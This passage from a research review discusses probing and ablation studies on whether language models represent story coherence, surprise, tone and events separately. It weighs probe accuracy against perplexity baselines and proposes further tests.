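In every model, the contradictory sentences had higher perplexity on average than the same sentences in coherent stories. Perplexity alone, the kind of baseline that the five checks on probing studies call for, separated the versions with an accuracy of 69% to 88%. In the two 8-billion-parameter models based on Llama, it did about as well as the probe, so the probe gives little evidence that their activations contain more information about the contradiction than their word probabilities do. The probe did clearly better than perplexity in the three Qwen models.

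To test for surprise, de Langis and colleagues used a third version of each story, which included the conflicting information but explained it away. In Mary's story, an acquaintance named Joan had overheard people talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. The cheeseburger now makes sense, although the earlier passage still mentions vegetarians and health food. Probes that separated coherent from incoherent stories with 80% to 92% accuracy at their best layer were only 41% to 64% accurate at separating the explained stories from the incoherent ones.

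The team concludes that the models may lack a robust representation of coherence and may be responding to unexpected events. The doubt about coherence is justified, but another result complicates the idea that the probes tracked surprise. If the cheeseburger was still surprising after it was explained, the probes should have been able to separate the explained stories from the coherent ones, but their accuracy was only 43% to 54%. If the explanation removed the surprise, the explained stories should have been easy to separate from the incoherent ones. Neither account fits well, and 25 stories of each kind may be too few for probes to learn such a subtle distinction.

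Other evidence suggests that models can represent more than surprise. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that language models represent categories of event, such as improbable, impossible and inconceivable, and that these representations distinguish the categories better than the models' output probabilities do. But Mary's order is possible in itself, so to recognise the problem, a model has to combine the order with a fact that holds only in this story.

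### Whether separate representations explain mismatch errors

Tone and events appear to be partly separate in language models. Wang's circuits could make a reply to good news sound angry, so tone doesn't have to follow events. The Tylenol test and the experiments on appraisals suggest that tone normally depends on events to some extent. This partial separation makes mismatches between tone and events possible, but it doesn't explain why a particular mismatch occurs.

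To explain such an error, we would have to show that, while the model was writing it, its representation of the tone was working and its representation of the event was missing, wrong or unused. None of these experiments showed this. Wang and colleagues measured tone but not coherence. De Langis and colleagues had models read stories in which people had planted contradictions. Reading and writing could go wrong for different reasons, although a model that fails to detect someone else's contradiction may well write one of its own.

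Researchers could test whether models represent mood and events separately by damaging the components that handle events and checking whether the tone survives, then doing the reverse. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, took a step towards the first test. In three small open models, they found features that become more active in texts with prominent characters, a clear sequence of events and a vivid setting. Removing these features made the models worse at predicting text, and more so the more story-like the text was (correlations of 0.83 to 0.86, compared with 0.07 or less for random features). It also made the two larger models worse at choosing the right ending for a four-sentence story, but had no comparable effect on science questions.

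The models therefore use these features for stories in particular. But the features don't respond only to events. One of them, which Liu and colleagues link to characters' agency, responds to personal growth and emotional experiences, and many others respond to punctuation. The team also didn't measure whether the stories kept their tone without the features.

As with video generators, a direct test would probe a model's activations while it makes an error of its own, such as writing that the sleeping dragon chases the prince. If the activations at that sentence still represent the dragon as asleep, researchers could strengthen that representation and see whether the model corrects the story. They could also weaken the representation of tone, which would be a more controlled test than asking the model to describe the same events in plain prose.

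Such tests need newer models. Apart from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the models in the main experiments have between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and most date from 2024. In de Langis's study, the two largest models had the most accurate probes at both points in the story, and one of them gave the best ratings, so current models may easily notice the problem with Mary's cheeseburger. Longer stories with several characters would be a harder test, because a model would have to remember many facts that are true only in the story.
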